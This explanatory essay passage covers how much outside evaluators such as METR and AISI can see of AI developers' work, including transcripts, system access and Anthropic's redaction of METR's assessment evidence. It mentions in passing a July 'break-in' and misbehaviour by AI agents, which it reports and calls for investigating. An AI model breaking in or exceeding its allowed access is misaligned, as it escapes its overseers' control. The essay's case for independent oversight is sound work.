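AI developers have let outsiders see far more than the makers of leaded petrol did. OpenAI gave METR's investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the July agents' work, including their unedited reasoning, and METR took no payment. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reports that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October 2026. AISI tests models before release and publishes unwelcome results.

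The companies still decide how much outsiders may see and disclose. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review but removed nothing. In November it used its right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and publishing such details might itself increase the danger. But readers cannot check METR's judgement about how fast AI is accelerating AI research, so they have to trust it.

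After the July break-in, The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations of the most serious incidents. Investigators would ask what drove the misbehaviour and how training produced it. Until the law requires these investigations, a company can decline to open its records, even after the most serious incident.
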